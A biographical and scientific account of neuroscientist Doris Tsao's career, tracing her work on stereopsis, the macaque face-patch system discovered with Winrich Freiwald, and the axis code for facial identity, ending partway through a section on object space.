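# Doris Tsao: the career and research of a neuroscientist of vision

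## Student years at Caltech and Harvard, and the first brain scans of monkeys (1993 to 2003)

Doris Tsao is a neuroscientist who studies how the brain uses the images in the eyes to perceive objects in space. With Winrich Freiwald, she discovered a system of six small regions in the macaque brain that process faces, and her laboratory later worked out how cells in those regions represent a face. Tsao and Freiwald shared the 2024 Kavli Prize in Neuroscience with Nancy Kanwisher, who had earlier found a face area in the human brain.

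Tsao set out to learn how the brain constructs three-dimensional space, and she began studying faces after several frustrating years on that problem.

### Electrodes, scanners and the visual system

Vision researchers study macaques because the monkeys' visual system closely resembles the human one and can be studied with implanted electrodes. In people, surgeons implant electrodes only for medical reasons, such as finding the source of epileptic seizures.

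Single-cell recording uses a fine electrode to pick up the electrical firing of one neuron. It shows exactly when that neuron fires and for which pictures, but nothing about the rest of the brain, and a day's work may yield only a few neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain at once, but measures neural activity indirectly, through the changes in blood oxygen that accompany it. Tsao's 2014 review *The Macaque Face Patch System* put the resolution of fMRI at about one cubic millimetre. That volume holds many thousands of neurons, and even immediate neighbours can respond to quite different things. Researchers were also still working out exactly how blood flow relates to firing.

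A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene or the kind of stimulus to which it responds. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did the classic work on receptive fields in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. A typical V1 cell responds to an edge at one orientation in one small spot of the scene. Signals pass from V1 through V2, V3 and V4, each with its own map of the visual scene, to inferotemporal (IT) cortex in the temporal lobe, which represents whole objects in monkeys. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* describes how receptive fields grow along this route and cells become more tolerant of changes in an object's position and size. Damage to IT cortex can remove the ability to recognise a particular class of objects, such as faces.

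### Caltech and the father's theory

Tsao entered the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in autumn 1993 and earned a bachelor's degree in biology and mathematics in 1996, according to the Kavli Prize's biography, *Doris Ying Tsao*. In an autobiographical essay, *Trusting a map in her own head*, she recalls being bored in biology classes and getting mediocre grades. She found mathematics beautiful but not something to spend her life on.

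She was still drawn to a question she had first asked in sixth grade, whether space is infinite. Infinite space seemed unlike anything in her experience, yet finite space seemed impossible to imagine, since even a wall around the universe would take up space. Shortly before college she tried to read Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, which argues that space belongs to the way the mind orders experience and not to things in themselves. If so, her question was at least partly about the mind. She did not follow all of the book, but its central idea struck her as a revelation.

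At Caltech, Tsao read Julian Jaynes's *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind*, which proposes that human consciousness arose only within recorded history. The book convinced her that consciousness was the deepest problem in science. She also learned of Hubel and Wiesel's experiments. In her Scientific American article *How the Brain Reads Faces*, she explains that the experiments appealed to her because the infinities in her mathematics courses had come to seem like symbolic magic, whereas the edges Hubel and Wiesel described were events in actual neurons.

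Her father turned these interests into a research plan. He is a mathematician and, according to Katsnelson's profile *Doris Tsao*, owned a company that designed artificial vision systems. On a family camping trip to Catalina Island, he handed her a paper to proofread. She had corrected the English in his papers for years without understanding them, but she could follow the argument in this one.

The paper tackled the correspondence problem. An eye or a camera flattens the world into a two-dimensional image and so loses depth. Two images from different viewpoints hold enough information to recover it, because near points shift more between the views than far ones. For two parallel cameras a distance *b* apart, each with focal length *f*, a point at depth *Z* lands in the two images with an offset *d* = *fb*/*Z*. Depth is easy to calculate once *d* is known, but finding *d* requires deciding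 which spot in the second image came from the same physical point as a given spot in the first. A hedge full of similar leaves offers many possible matches, and slanted surfaces are even harder to match because their images stretch or shrink from one view to the other.

Her father's solution was a set of "dynamic receptive fields". In his theory, the patch of the image that a V1 cell responds to can move, rather than staying fixed as in the textbook account. When a change of viewpoint warps the image, the receptive fields warp to compensate. They reach the right warp by following the gradient of an energy function, shifting at each step in the direction that lowers the function fastest. The resulting warp encodes the three-dimensional layout of the scene, because how far each part of the image moves between views depends on its distance from the viewer. The theory drew on "shifter circuits",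 a scheme for rerouting visual signals that Bruno Olshausen had developed as a graduate student at Caltech.

Tsao says the theory's geometry attracted her: every change in the world would induce an opposite change in a mirror space inside the brain. The theory was then purely mathematical, with no evidence that neurons behaved this way, and she decided to look for neurons that did.

### Three years in primary visual cortex

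In autumn 1996 Tsao began a doctorate at Harvard with Margaret Livingstone, who was mapping receptive fields in V1 of awake monkeys and worked closely with Hubel. Stereopsis, the perception of depth from small differences between the two eyes' images, was a natural test case for the theory because the eyes are two viewpoints and an experimenter can show each a slightly different picture. Tsao hoped to prove that stereoscopic depth makes the receptive fields of V1 cells change.

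She fitted monkeys with 3D goggles, showed them images and recorded from one neuron at a time. "I got nothing," she said of those three years in *How Our Brains See Faces* (2024), an interview that Scientific American Custom Media produced for the Kavli Prize. That somewhat understates the results, because the recordings did add to knowledge of how V1 cells handle disparity (the offset between a point's positions in the two eyes), though they did not show the theory's moving receptive fields. Tsao Lab's *Publications* page lists a 1999 paper with Livingstone on V1 neurons selective for disparity, and a second V1 paper in 2003 with Livingstone and Bevil Conway, a fellow student.

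One observation in particular persuaded Tsao to look beyond V1. When she showed a monkey a surface that jutted out vividly in depth, V1 cells did not respond if the surface had no texture. This is probably because a small receptive field in the middle of a blank surface contains no edge, so the cell has nothing to match between the eyes. Yet a viewer sees the whole surface at a definite depth, so some later stage must fill it in, and she concluded that the key computations of 3D vision happen beyond V1. Her father's theory could still explain later areas, and the two eventually published a developed version of it in the journal *PNAS*.

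It did not show where she should look instead, and an electrode that records a few neurons a day is a poor tool for searching a whole brain.

### Scanning for depth

Around Tsao's third year in the laboratory, Livingstone ran into Roger Tootell at a conference. Tootell wanted someone to help start fMRI of monkeys at Massachusetts General Hospital. Few groups could do this at the time, because the animal has to sit awake in the scanner and keep its eyes on one point. Tootell's collaborators Guy Orban and Wim Vanduffel invited Tsao to Leuven in Belgium, where Vanduffel already had the method working. Vanduffel also performed the surgeries on the first two animals in Boston. Soon Tsao was scanning every day, with the monkeys wearing red-green glasses.

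Tsao, Vanduffel and colleagues published the main result in 2003 as *Stereopsis Activates V3A and Caudal Intraparietal Areas in Macaques and Humans*. Earlier recordings had found disparity-tuned cells in many areas, but nobody had compared those areas systematically using the same stimuli and analysis. The team scanned monkeys and people while they looked at stimuli nearer or farther than the point of fixation, and compared the activity with that for stimuli at zero disparity, in the plane of fixation. In macaques the difference was largest in V3, V3A and a region at the back of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. In humans it was largest in V3A and three other areas, one of them in the rear of the parietal lobe. In both species, a small cluster of areas where the parietal and occipital lobes meet seemed to specialise in stereopsis.

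The parietal part of this finding has held up better than the part about V3A. Van Dromme, Premereur and colleagues (2016), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Drives Inferotemporal Activations During Three-Dimensional Object Vision*, temporarily switched off the caudal intraparietal area in macaques and found that the animals became worse at categorising objects by their depth structure. This is causal evidence, which a scan alone cannot give. *Neural Selectivity for Visual Motion in Macaque Area V3A* reports that V3A stood out in imaging of both species for its response to disparity, yet single-cell recordings found its neurons about as selective as those in other visual areas outside V1. An area can evidently stand out in a scan without its individual cells being unusual, and the same concern would soon apply to Tsao's scans of monkeys viewing faces.

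The depth scans had given Tsao what she needed, a target in the parietal lobe, and she could have gone straight back to recording there. Instead she began what she calls a "20-year detour".

### A face area in humans, and perhaps in monkeys

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues reported an area in the human temporal lobe that responded much more strongly to pictures of faces than of other objects. It seemed to lie in the same place in every person they scanned, which suggested that the brain processes faces in a distinct area of cortex.

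Tsao read the paper as a graduate student and was bewildered. When she introspected, faces did not seem so different from other visual forms. She was also used to brain parts with obscure names and vague functions. In Scientific American, she writes that an area for faces seemed "all too comprehensible and therefore impossible". She had expected the brain's code for objects to be horribly complicated.

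The existing evidence from monkeys gave her some grounds for doubt. Charles Gross had discovered face-selective neurons in macaque IT cortex decades earlier, but they appeared to be scattered through the region, with at most some concentration along the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe. The two sets of findings seemed to imply that humans and monkeys organise object recognition in fundamentally different ways. But Gross had used electrodes in monkeys and Kanwisher had used fMRI in people, so the difference might have come from the methods rather than the species.

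Tsao could now remove that difference by repeating Kanwisher's experiment in monkeys. It would take about one night of scanning, so little would be lost if it failed. Success would be valuable because, in a monkey, she could follow the scan with electrode recordings. On the first night, a region of the temporal lobe responded more to faces than to other objects, and it did so again when she rescanned the animal.

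Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues published the full study, *Faces and objects in macaque cerebral cortex*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2003. In the basic design, the animal kept its gaze at the centre of the screen while blocks of scrambled faces, intact faces, scrambled objects and intact objects appeared in turn. The objects were hands, bodies, fruits and technological items. Scrambling breaks up the shape of a picture but keeps some of its simpler visual properties, so it helps to separate responses to objects from responses to patches of light and dark. Comparing intact faces with intact objects then isolates what is particular to faces.

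Much of the work went into ruling out duller explanations. The team mapped the face-selective patches in ten sessions spread over almost six months and varied the experiment as they went:

- Some sessions showed the pictures in fully random order, with each of five non-face categories appearing as often as faces, so that faces did not stand out by their frequency.
- One used line drawings, which removes colour and skin texture as cues.
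- One used macaque faces.
- Another kept only the moments when the monkey's gaze stayed within a window of two degrees, which limits the effect of eye movements.

The pattern of patches stayed consistent throughout and appeared in three monkeys. One of them had never seen any of the pictures before its scan, so familiarity with the test images cannot explain the patches, though a lifetime of looking at faces might.

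Tsao and her colleagues also scanned people, and concluded that the macaque patches resembled the human ones in relative size and number. When they stretched a map of the macaque brain onto a human one, using visual areas known in both species as landmarks, a macaque patch fell close to Kanwisher's face area. They called this a possible homology, meaning that the two might descend from the same region in a common ancestor, and an overlap between stretched maps does not support a much stronger conclusion.

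The paper also reported that the patches sat inside a much larger stretch of cortex, running from V4 to the front of IT cortex, that responded better to intact objects than to scrambled ones. Within it, different categories of object produced different patterns of activity. The macaque data thus showed both small regions that responded mainly to faces and information about objects in general spread widely around them.

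The count of six patches came after the 2003 study, though later accounts often link that number to it. Tsao writes in Scientific American that the initial experiments revealed two nearby patches, and that further scanning brought the count to six in each hemisphere. The map of all six in her 2014 review comes from a 2008 paper. She credits the increase to a contrast agent that strengthened the signal severalfold and, in the interview with Scientific American Custom Media, to a better coil, the part of the scanner that picks up the signal. Some of the 2003 scans had already used a contrast agent, so the coil probably made a real difference.

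Tsao received her doctorate in 2002. Caltech invited her to give a job talk because of the face scans, but did not offer her the position. Many people doubted that a few blurry blobs of blood flow could reveal anything profound about the brain. They reasonably objected that a patch might light up because it contained slightly more face-selective neurons than the cortex around it, while most of its cells did something else. More scans could not settle the question, however consistent the results, because answering it required recording from the cells in a patch with an electrode.

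## Finding and mapping the face patches with Winrich Freiwald (2003 to 2010)

The face cells that Charles Gross reported in the early 1970s had seemed to be scattered through IT cortex, and later recordings changed this picture only a little. Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues (2006) wrote in *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells* that face cells made up at most 20 to 30% of the cells in any region earlier researchers had sampled.

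If that was the whole truth, the people at Caltech who had doubted Tsao's scans were right. But it was quite possible that everyone had missed a region full of face cells. The most prominent patch covers only about 16 square millimetres of cortex, so an electrode lowered without a map could easily miss it.

### Aiming an electrode

Winrich Freiwald was a postdoctoral researcher in Nancy Kanwisher's laboratory when he emailed Tsao to ask if he could watch one of her monkey scans. He soon joined the project, and the two set out to get an electrode into a face patch. They used fMRI to aim it:

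1. They trained two macaques to keep their gaze on a spot in return for juice, and scanned them while pictures appeared. A face patch was any region that responded significantly more to faces than to bodies, fruits, gadgets, hands and scrambled patterns. One animal had 30 sessions of about three hours and the other had 10, and the patches stayed in the same places.
2. They worked out the coordinates of the "middle face patch", the most prominent one, and fixed a plastic chamber to the skull so that it pointed roughly at the patch.
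3. They put a grid of holes inside the chamber, with oil-filled markers that show up in a scan, and took a detailed anatomical image. Lining up this image with the map of face responses told them which holes led to the centre of the patch.
4. They lowered a fine tungsten electrode through those holes and recorded from every cell they met, whatever it responded to.

The middle patch lay on the lower lip of the superior temporal sulcus in one monkey and at the bottom of the sulcus in the other, so each monkey needed its own map.

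Tsao recalls that the first neuron they recorded responded selectively to faces. They moved the electrode slightly and found another. By the fourth or fifth, they realised all the cells were face cells. She had naively expected cells in a face area to respond to specific individuals, but each of these responded to many different faces. At about one in the morning, as they prepared to pull the electrode out, she looked in an atlas to see what lay above the patch. It was auditory cortex, so she shook her keys as the electrode passed through it, and the cells fired in rhythm. She got home around three and called her father to say she thought she had got the Caltech job.

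Three weeks later Freiwald returned to Germany for an independent position, and Tsao carried on alone in Margaret Livingstone's laboratory. She tried monkey, cartoon, upside-down, blurred and partly hidden faces, as well as objects that looked like faces. Within a few months she had enough data for several papers and wanted to put everything into one. Livingstone advised her to lead with the concentration of face cells.

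### A region of face cells

The 2006 paper covers 405 neurons in the two monkeys. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, in random order, from a set of 96: 16 faces and 80 images of other things. For each cell the team calculated a selectivity index,

(*F* − *O*) / (*F* + *O*),

where *F* is the average response to faces and *O* the average response to everything else. A cell that responds twice as strongly to faces scores one third, which was the usual threshold for calling a cell face-selective. The average magnitude here was about 0.9 in both animals, equivalent to a ratio of 19 to 1 in one and 14 to 1 in the other. All but 8 of 310 visually responsive cells passed the threshold, or 97%. That figure includes some cells that faces suppressed; counting only those that faces excited, the share was 90%.

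The word "entirely" in the title slightly overstates the evidence. The team recorded through three neighbouring grid holes in each monkey, so the results cover two or three millimetres at the centre of the patch but not its edges. About a fifth of the neurons also gave no clear response to any of the 96 pictures. The team tested 14 of these further, and nine responded to faces that the set had left out, such as profiles or monkey faces. Neither point gives much support to the original objection that a patch might be mostly ordinary cortex with a few extra face cells.

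Tsao and her colleagues also found that the cells' responses to faces did not depend on familiarity with the test pictures. The cells responded slightly more to 48 new faces than to the 16 familiar ones. Turning faces upside down cut the average response by more than half, even though an inverted picture has the same edges and contrasts as an upright one, so the cells were probably not reacting to a simple visual property of faces.

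The team also found an early answer to how cells that respond to so many faces could help to recognise any one of them. The information was in the pattern of responses across the population. The team took the joint response of 94 cells to a picture on one trial and looked for the closest match among the average responses on other trials. This identified the particular face 74% of the time, against about 1% by chance.

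*Nature* rejected the paper. One referee wrote, "Why is it particularly interesting to find a cluster of face cells?" *Science* accepted it. The best answer to the referee is probably that Tsao could return to the same three holes day after day and find face cells every time, whereas her predecessors had to hunt for them. This made it feasible to test in hundreds of ways how the same cells responded to one kind of object.

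### A small laboratory in Bremen

Tsao wanted to keep working on the patches rather than take the usual postdoctoral position in someone else's laboratory. A Sofia Kovalevskaya Award from Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation funded her own group at the University of Bremen, down the hall from Freiwald.

Accounts differ on whether this began in 2004 or 2006. The *Science* paper, accepted in December 2005, already lists a Bremen address for Tsao and credits the award, so 2004 is the more likely date for the award and the appointment. She may have moved permanently somewhat later, since the paper lists Harvard first.

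The laboratory was a converted portable classroom, and the signal that tracked the monkey's eyes shook whenever anyone walked in. Nicole Schweers, the technician, had sold eggs at the Bremen market. Sebastian Moeller had trained in architecture, and Piercesare Grimaldi, who joined later, had a background in neural development.

By now the group was working with all six patches. *Comparing face patch systems in macaques and humans* (2008), by Tsao, Moeller and Freiwald, describes their regular arrangement along the macaque temporal lobe. They are named for their positions: one posterior patch (PL), two middle ones (ML and MF) and three anterior ones (AL, AF and AM). The paper also reports a fourth human face area, further forward than the three already known, which makes the human system look more like the macaque one. Nobody yet knew whether the patches were connected, or why a brain would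 need more than one.

### Linking the patches with electric current

In *Patches with Links*, Moeller, Freiwald and Tsao (2008) used microstimulation to study the connections between the face patches. Microstimulation passes a small current through an electrode to activate nearby neurons. If those neurons drive cells elsewhere, blood flow should rise there too, and a scanner can detect the change across nearly the whole brain.

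The team used four macaques and aimed at the patches much as before, with angled grids that let them reach four patches through one chamber in one animal. They first recorded from each site to confirm that its cells preferred faces. Then, inside the scanner, the monkey looked at a small cross on a grey screen while the team alternated blocks of about half a minute without stimulation and blocks with a 200-millisecond burst of electrical pulses every second. Because there was no picture on the screen, any difference between the blocks had to come from the current.

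Stimulating one face patch activated other face patches. As a control, the team also stimulated sites just outside ML and AM, which did not activate the face patches. If the current had simply spread through the tissue, or if neighbouring parts of IT cortex were connected indiscriminately, the results would have been much the same in both cases. Freiwald called seeing the patches work together "a joyful moment" in Scientific American's *How the Brain’s Face Code Might Unlock the Mysteries of Perception* (2018).

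Another experiment combined the current with pictures. If the current activates a fraction *p* of the neurons in a patch, a picture activates a fraction *q*, and the two act independently, together they activate *p* + *q* − *pq*, because neurons that respond to both count only once. Moeller and his colleagues fitted this model to the responses to faces, then used it to predict the response to other objects plus current. When they stimulated ML, the model predicted a signal change of 2.77% in ML, and the scanner measured 2.73%. The match was less close in AF, and the signal in AM was too weak to judge. Overall, the current seems to have added activity without much altering how the patches responded to what the monkey saw.

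A scan shows that activity in one patch leads to activity in another, but the link may be indirect, with the signal passing through a third patch. Blood flow also takes seconds to respond, so these data could not show the order in which the patches normally work.

### Measuring a cartoon face

Tsao and Livingstone (2008), in *Mechanisms of Face Perception*, pointed out that recognising a face involves two tasks with conflicting demands. Detecting a face depends on what all faces share, while identifying whose it is depends on how they differ. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, used cartoons to study how the middle patch handled both tasks.

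The researchers used a cartoon face because it was simple enough to control completely. It had seven parts: hair, outline, eyes, irises, eyebrows, nose and mouth. Cells responded to cartoons 83% as strongly as to photographs of faces, compared with 17% for other objects, so the drawings were a fair substitute. The researchers first tested 33 cells with all 128 possible combinations of the parts. Each cell depended on one to four parts, which differed from cell to cell.

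The main experiment varied the shape of the parts. The researchers defined 19 features, such as the distance between the eyes, the size of the irises and the slant of the eyebrows, and gave each one 11 possible values. A new cartoon appeared every 117 milliseconds, with all 19 features set at random, while the electrode recorded one cell. By averaging over thousands of cartoons, they worked out how that cell's firing depended on each feature separately. They did this for 272 cells in three monkeys.

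Nine in ten cells were tuned to at least one feature, and these were tuned to about three on average. More than half responded to the face's aspect ratio (its width relative to its height), and nearly half to iris size. Very few responded to the nose or mouth.

Most of the tuning curves (62%) peaked at one extreme of a facial feature's range, and two thirds of those had their minimum at the opposite extreme. This ramp-shaped tuning was surprising because one might expect a neuron to respond most to a particular value, such as a medium distance between the eyes, and less on either side of it. The tuning held even for faces that no primate has, with eyes almost merged into one or pushed out to the edges of the head.

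With ramp-shaped tuning, each firing rate corresponds to one distance between the eyes, so a low rate is as informative as a high one. If a cell instead fired most at a middle distance, the same lower rate could mean that the eyes were closer together or farther apart than that. Ramp-shaped tuning also means that a particular face is represented by a set of firing rates, one from each cell, rather than by a single cell. Equivalently, the face is a point in a "face space" whose dimensions are the features. Tsao's laboratory later developed this idea into the axis code.

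The cells' tuning to each feature depended partly on the rest of the face. When the researchers showed a single cartoon feature alone and varied it, 14 of 49 cells lost their tuning. In the rest, tuning was weaker but kept roughly the same shape. When the researchers turned the face upside down, cells lost their tuning to eyebrows, and tuning to the mouth appeared where there had been little before. The mouth in an inverted face sits where the eyes and eyebrows would normally be, so the cells seem to have interpreted each feature according to what belongs in that position in an upright face.

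These results depend to some extent on the researchers' choices. They picked the 19 features because people have names for them, not because of evidence that the brain uses them. Cartoons also leave out skin, texture and three-dimensional shape, and the study covered only the middle patch.

### One face from eight directions

Caltech interviewed Tsao again around her second year in Bremen and this time offered her the job, which she began in January 2009. Freiwald moved to the Rockefeller University in New York. In their last joint study of this period, published in *Science* in 2010, they investigated what the different patches were for.

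Images of the same face in profile and from the front are very different, often more different than images of two people seen from the same angle. In *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, Freiwald and Tsao showed monkeys images of 25 people in eight views each: both full profiles, both half profiles, straight ahead, up, down and from behind. They recorded from AL, AM and the middle patches, and pooled the data from the middle patches because the results there were so similar. They used three monkeys in total and recorded from two at each location.

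| Patch | Response to head direction | Cells tuned to identity | Average delay before cells respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML and MF | Specific to particular views | 19% | 88 milliseconds |
| AL | Same for mirror-image views | 45% | 104 milliseconds |
| AM | Nearly the same for all views except the back of the head | 73% | 124 milliseconds |

The cells in AL were the most surprising. A cell there that fired for a left profile typically fired almost as strongly for a right profile, and hardly at all for a face looking straight ahead. In AM, the population's response to one person in left profile was more like its response to that person looking up than like its response to someone else in left profile. A few AM cells fired for only one or two of the 25 people, from almost any angle.

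The results also explained why AL and AM had looked less selective for faces than the middle patches when tested with the standard set of pictures, even though they lay further along the route. Every face in that set looked straight ahead. Many AL cells that had seemed unresponsive to faces fired for profiles, and some AM cells fired each for a particular person.

Freiwald and Tsao proposed that the patches work in sequence. Cells in the middle patches respond to one view, AL cells combine mirror-image views, and AM cells combine all views. The response delays fit this order, since AM responds 20 milliseconds after AL. If AM received its main input directly from the middle patches, AM and AL should respond at about the same time. A single forward pass cannot fully explain the results, however, because the cells' ability to tell people apart regardless of view kept improving well after their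 first response. Feedback between patches, or further processing within them, probably contributes.

### Built in or learned

The four studies could not test whether evolution built the patches for faces. The patches sit in similar places in every monkey, which might suggest that it did, but the two monkeys in the 2006 paper were three and six years old, and none of the studies controlled what the animals had seen since birth. The preference for upright faces could also come from experience, since monkeys usually see faces upright. Freiwald and Tsao found that responses in AM identified people the monkeys had never met from different angles, and suggested that the system might already contain whatever can be known in advance about a symmetrical three-dimensional head. They left open how much of that came from earlier learning.

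Livingstone, who had co-authored two of the four papers, later tested the question directly. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) in her laboratory raised macaques that never saw a face. Their carers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible, and dividers hid the other monkeys in the room. After a year, scans showed no face patches. Regions for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in the usual places, so the upbringing had not damaged the visual system in general. When free to look anywhere, these monkeys preferred hands, while normally raised monkeys preferred faces.

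This is strong evidence that the patches need experience of faces for their "formation (or maintenance)", in the words of the paper's abstract. The patches could therefore be inborn and disappear through lack of use. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, made that less likely by scanning normally raised macaques from the age of one month and finding that the patches emerged over the first year. Still, other researchers have recorded face-selective neurons in macaques less than six weeks old, and fMRI may miss early selectivity because an infant brain's metabolism is immature.

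The evidence against Livingstone's view comes mainly from behaviour. The review *Face processing in animal models* (2024) describes Japanese macaques that were raised for several months without seeing faces and still preferred to look at human and monkey faces. The review takes this as a sign of a hard-wired representation of faces. The finding conflicts with the preference for hands in Arcaro's animals. But looking towards faces does not require a face patch, and structures below the cortex could be enough to guide an infant's gaze. Findings in people blind from birth are harder for Livingstone's side to explain, because parts of their temporal lobe respond specifically to faces, which they have never seen.

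In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an image-recognition network after removing every picture that contained a face. The network still formed a face-selective module, though a less specialised one, so experience with other objects was evidently enough. Arcaro's monkeys also saw plenty of other objects but did not develop face patches, which makes the network a doubtful guide to how the patches develop in a brain.

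Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, offer an account of why face patches have fixed locations but need experience to develop. Macaques are born with maps of the visual scene throughout their visual cortex, and the parts that represent the centre of gaze respond best to small, curved shapes. Faces are rich in such shapes, so experience with them would turn the same stretch of cortex into face patches in every animal. As support, they cite young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart and developed symbol regions in consistent places, though macaques cannot have evolved to recognise those symbols. The theory would also explain why, in the 2006 recordings, the only objects besides faces that excited the middle patch as a whole were round ones, among them a clock and an apple.

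## The Caltech laboratory and the code for faces and objects (2009 to 2021)

Tsao brought her Bremen team to Caltech. Grimaldi injected tracers into the face patches to follow the nerve fibres between them, Moeller tested how stimulating a patch changed what a monkey saw, and a new graduate student, Shay Ohayon, studied how cells detect a face. In 2013 Tsao gave a Presidential Lecture on the face patches at the Society for Neuroscience's conference, and included a few slides about her father's models at the end. The publicity helped the laboratory grow. The postdoctoral researchers who joined included Le Chang, who worked out a code for faces, and Pinglei Bao, who extended it to other objects.

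In 2015 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder of biomedical research, named Tsao an HHMI Investigator. Tsao writes that the money let her take on the projects she found most exciting, even if they were not ready to defend to a government grant panel. It helped fund Chang's and Bao's studies, which also had government grants.

### A space of realistic faces

The cartoon experiments had shown ramp-shaped tuning only in the middle patches and only for hand-picked features. They had not tested AM, where a few cells looked like detectors for individuals. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) tested both the middle patches and AM with realistic faces that they could vary as precisely as the cartoons.

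They started from photographs of 200 people looking straight ahead and marked 58 landmarks on each by hand. The positions of the landmarks gave the face's shape. They then warped each photograph until its landmarks sat at the average positions for all 200 people. The warped photographs captured each face's appearance independent of its shape, such as hair colour and how light or dark the eyes are.

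Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most, reduced each of these two descriptions to 25 numbers. Each face was then a list of 50 numbers, or one point in a 50-dimensional face space. Most dimensions changed several parts of the face together. The first shape dimension, for example, altered the hairline, face width and eye height. Every point in the space corresponds to a realistic face, so Chang and Tsao could generate as many faces as they liked, and they drew 2,000 at random.

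Chang and Tsao showed two monkeys each face three to five times, for 150 milliseconds each time, and recorded 106 cells in the middle patches and 99 in AM. On average, a cell was tuned to about six of the 50 dimensions. Cells in the middle patches mostly favoured shape, and cells in AM mostly favoured appearance. This fits the earlier finding that AM cells respond to a person from almost any angle, because turning the head moves the landmarks but does not change the colour of the hair.

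### One axis for each cell

A simple formula describes the firing of these cells well:

response = **a** · **x** + *b*

Here **x** is the list of 50 numbers for a face, **a** is a list of 50 weights for the cell, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The weights define a direction in face space, called the cell's axis. In this model, the axis code, the cell's response depends only on how far along its axis the face lies.

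Suppose faces vary in only two dimensions, and a cell has **a** = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 0. Its response to the face (5, 0) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, and its response to the face (1, 3) is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. The responses are the same because the difference between the faces, (−4, 3), is at right angles to the cell's axis. A second cell with the axis (1, 0) responds with 5 to the first face and 1 to the second. If the first cell responds with 3 and the second with 5, the face must be (5, 0). Identifying a face in 50 dimensions takes at least 50 cells with suitably different axes, and more in practice because firing is noisy.

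The main alternative was an exemplar code, in which each cell has a preferred face and fires less for faces that differ more from it. A cell that preferred (5, 0) would respond much less to (1, 3), which is 5 units away. Many models of object recognition assumed a code like this, and the highly selective cells in AM seemed to support them.

Rodrigo Quian Quiroga had good reason to favour exemplars. He had found cells in the human hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, that respond to one person, whether the patient sees that person's picture or reads their name. He lost a bet with Tsao that her idea was wrong. Chang and Tsao thank him in the paper for "an inspiring conversation".

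The deciding evidence came from cells' responses to faces that differed only at right angles to the cell's axis. The axis code predicts no change in firing across these faces, while an exemplar code predicts a peak at the preferred face and a decline on either side. Chang and Tsao simulated exemplar cells with the same noise and selectivity as the real ones, and the simulated cells showed the peak. The responses of the real AM cells were almost flat, even among the most selective cells. This flat tuning also explains why some of the most selective cells fired for several people who looked nothing alike. Those people's faces all lay far along the cell's axis and differed in directions that did not affect its firing.

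Chang and Tsao then calculated the axis for each of 22 cells during the recording session and generated a grid of 144 faces that varied along that axis and along one direction perpendicular to it. Firing changed steeply along the axis but varied only 8.5% as much in the perpendicular direction, even though the faces looked drastically different.

### Predicting firing and rebuilding faces

To test whether the formula could predict a cell's responses to new faces, Chang and Tsao fitted several models to the responses to 1,900 faces and tested them on the other 100. They passed the output of the axis and exemplar models through a curve, since firing rates do not rise in a perfectly straight line.

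| Model | Variation in firing explained |
|---|---|
| Axis code in the 50-dimensional face space | 57% |
| Exemplar code in the same space | 42% |
| Axis code with dimensions taken from unaligned images | 30% |
| Units from a network trained to identify faces | 30% |
| Most that noise in the recordings allowed | 71% |

The axis code therefore explained about 80% of what any model could have explained. The model in the third row uses the same formula but does little more than half as well, which shows how much the result depended on choosing good dimensions. The comparison with the network is less informative because it set 52 units picked at random from the network's last layer against 50 dimensions chosen to capture as much variation as possible.

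Chang and Tsao also ran the calculation in reverse, reconstructing faces from firing rates. They used the responses to 1,999 faces to work out how to convert firing rates into the 50 numbers, then applied this to the face they had left out. The reconstruction was closer to the correct face than to any of 39 others about 75% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. They also showed 78 people online a reconstruction, the face the monkey had seen and a random alternative. People matched the reconstruction to the correct face 88% of the time, but only 70% when the alternative was the most similar of 39 faces.

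The reconstructions look strikingly lifelike, partly because every point in the face space is a lifelike face, so even a poor reconstruction would look like somebody. The identification rates are better evidence, and they are impressive for so few cells. "It really speaks to how compact and efficient this feature-based neural code is," Tsao said in Scientific American's *How We Save Face*. She and Chang compare the code to colour on a screen, where mixtures of red, green and blue replace a separate detector for every hue.

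News coverage said that the study had "cracked the code" for recognising faces. *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (Rossion and Taubert, 2017) rejected this, pointing out that researchers had long proposed that populations of cells encode individual faces. It called the alternative, one neuron for each face, a straw man. This is a fair objection to the headlines, and Tsao's own 2006 paper had already identified faces from a population of cells, but it is a weak objection to the experiment. An exemplar code can also use a whole population, with each face partly activating many cells, and the experiment distinguished that kind of population code from the axis code.

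The result is also limited in scope, because all the faces were human, had neutral expressions and were unfamiliar to the monkeys. The laboratory later found that the cells use a different code for familiar faces. The result also does not rule out cells elsewhere in the brain that respond to specific individuals. Cao and colleagues (2025) describe such cells in the human amygdala and hippocampus, and Chang and Tsao suggested that cells like these could get their input from axis cells.

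### A map of object space

In October 2018 the MacArthur Foundation awarded Tsao a fellowship of $625,000 over five years, to spend as she chose. By then her laboratory was also studying the rest of IT cortex. Researchers had found patches for faces, bodies, scenes and colours, but large areas between them had no known function.

In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, Bao, She and colleagues (2020) explored one of these areas using the methods that had worked for faces. They stimulated it electrically while scanning the monkey and found three connected patches, which they called the "no man's land" network. They then recorded from its cells while showing 51 objects from 24 angles, or 1,224 pictures. According to Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson*, the cells responded strongly to spiders, helicopters and chairs, which have little in common except thin parts that stick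 out.

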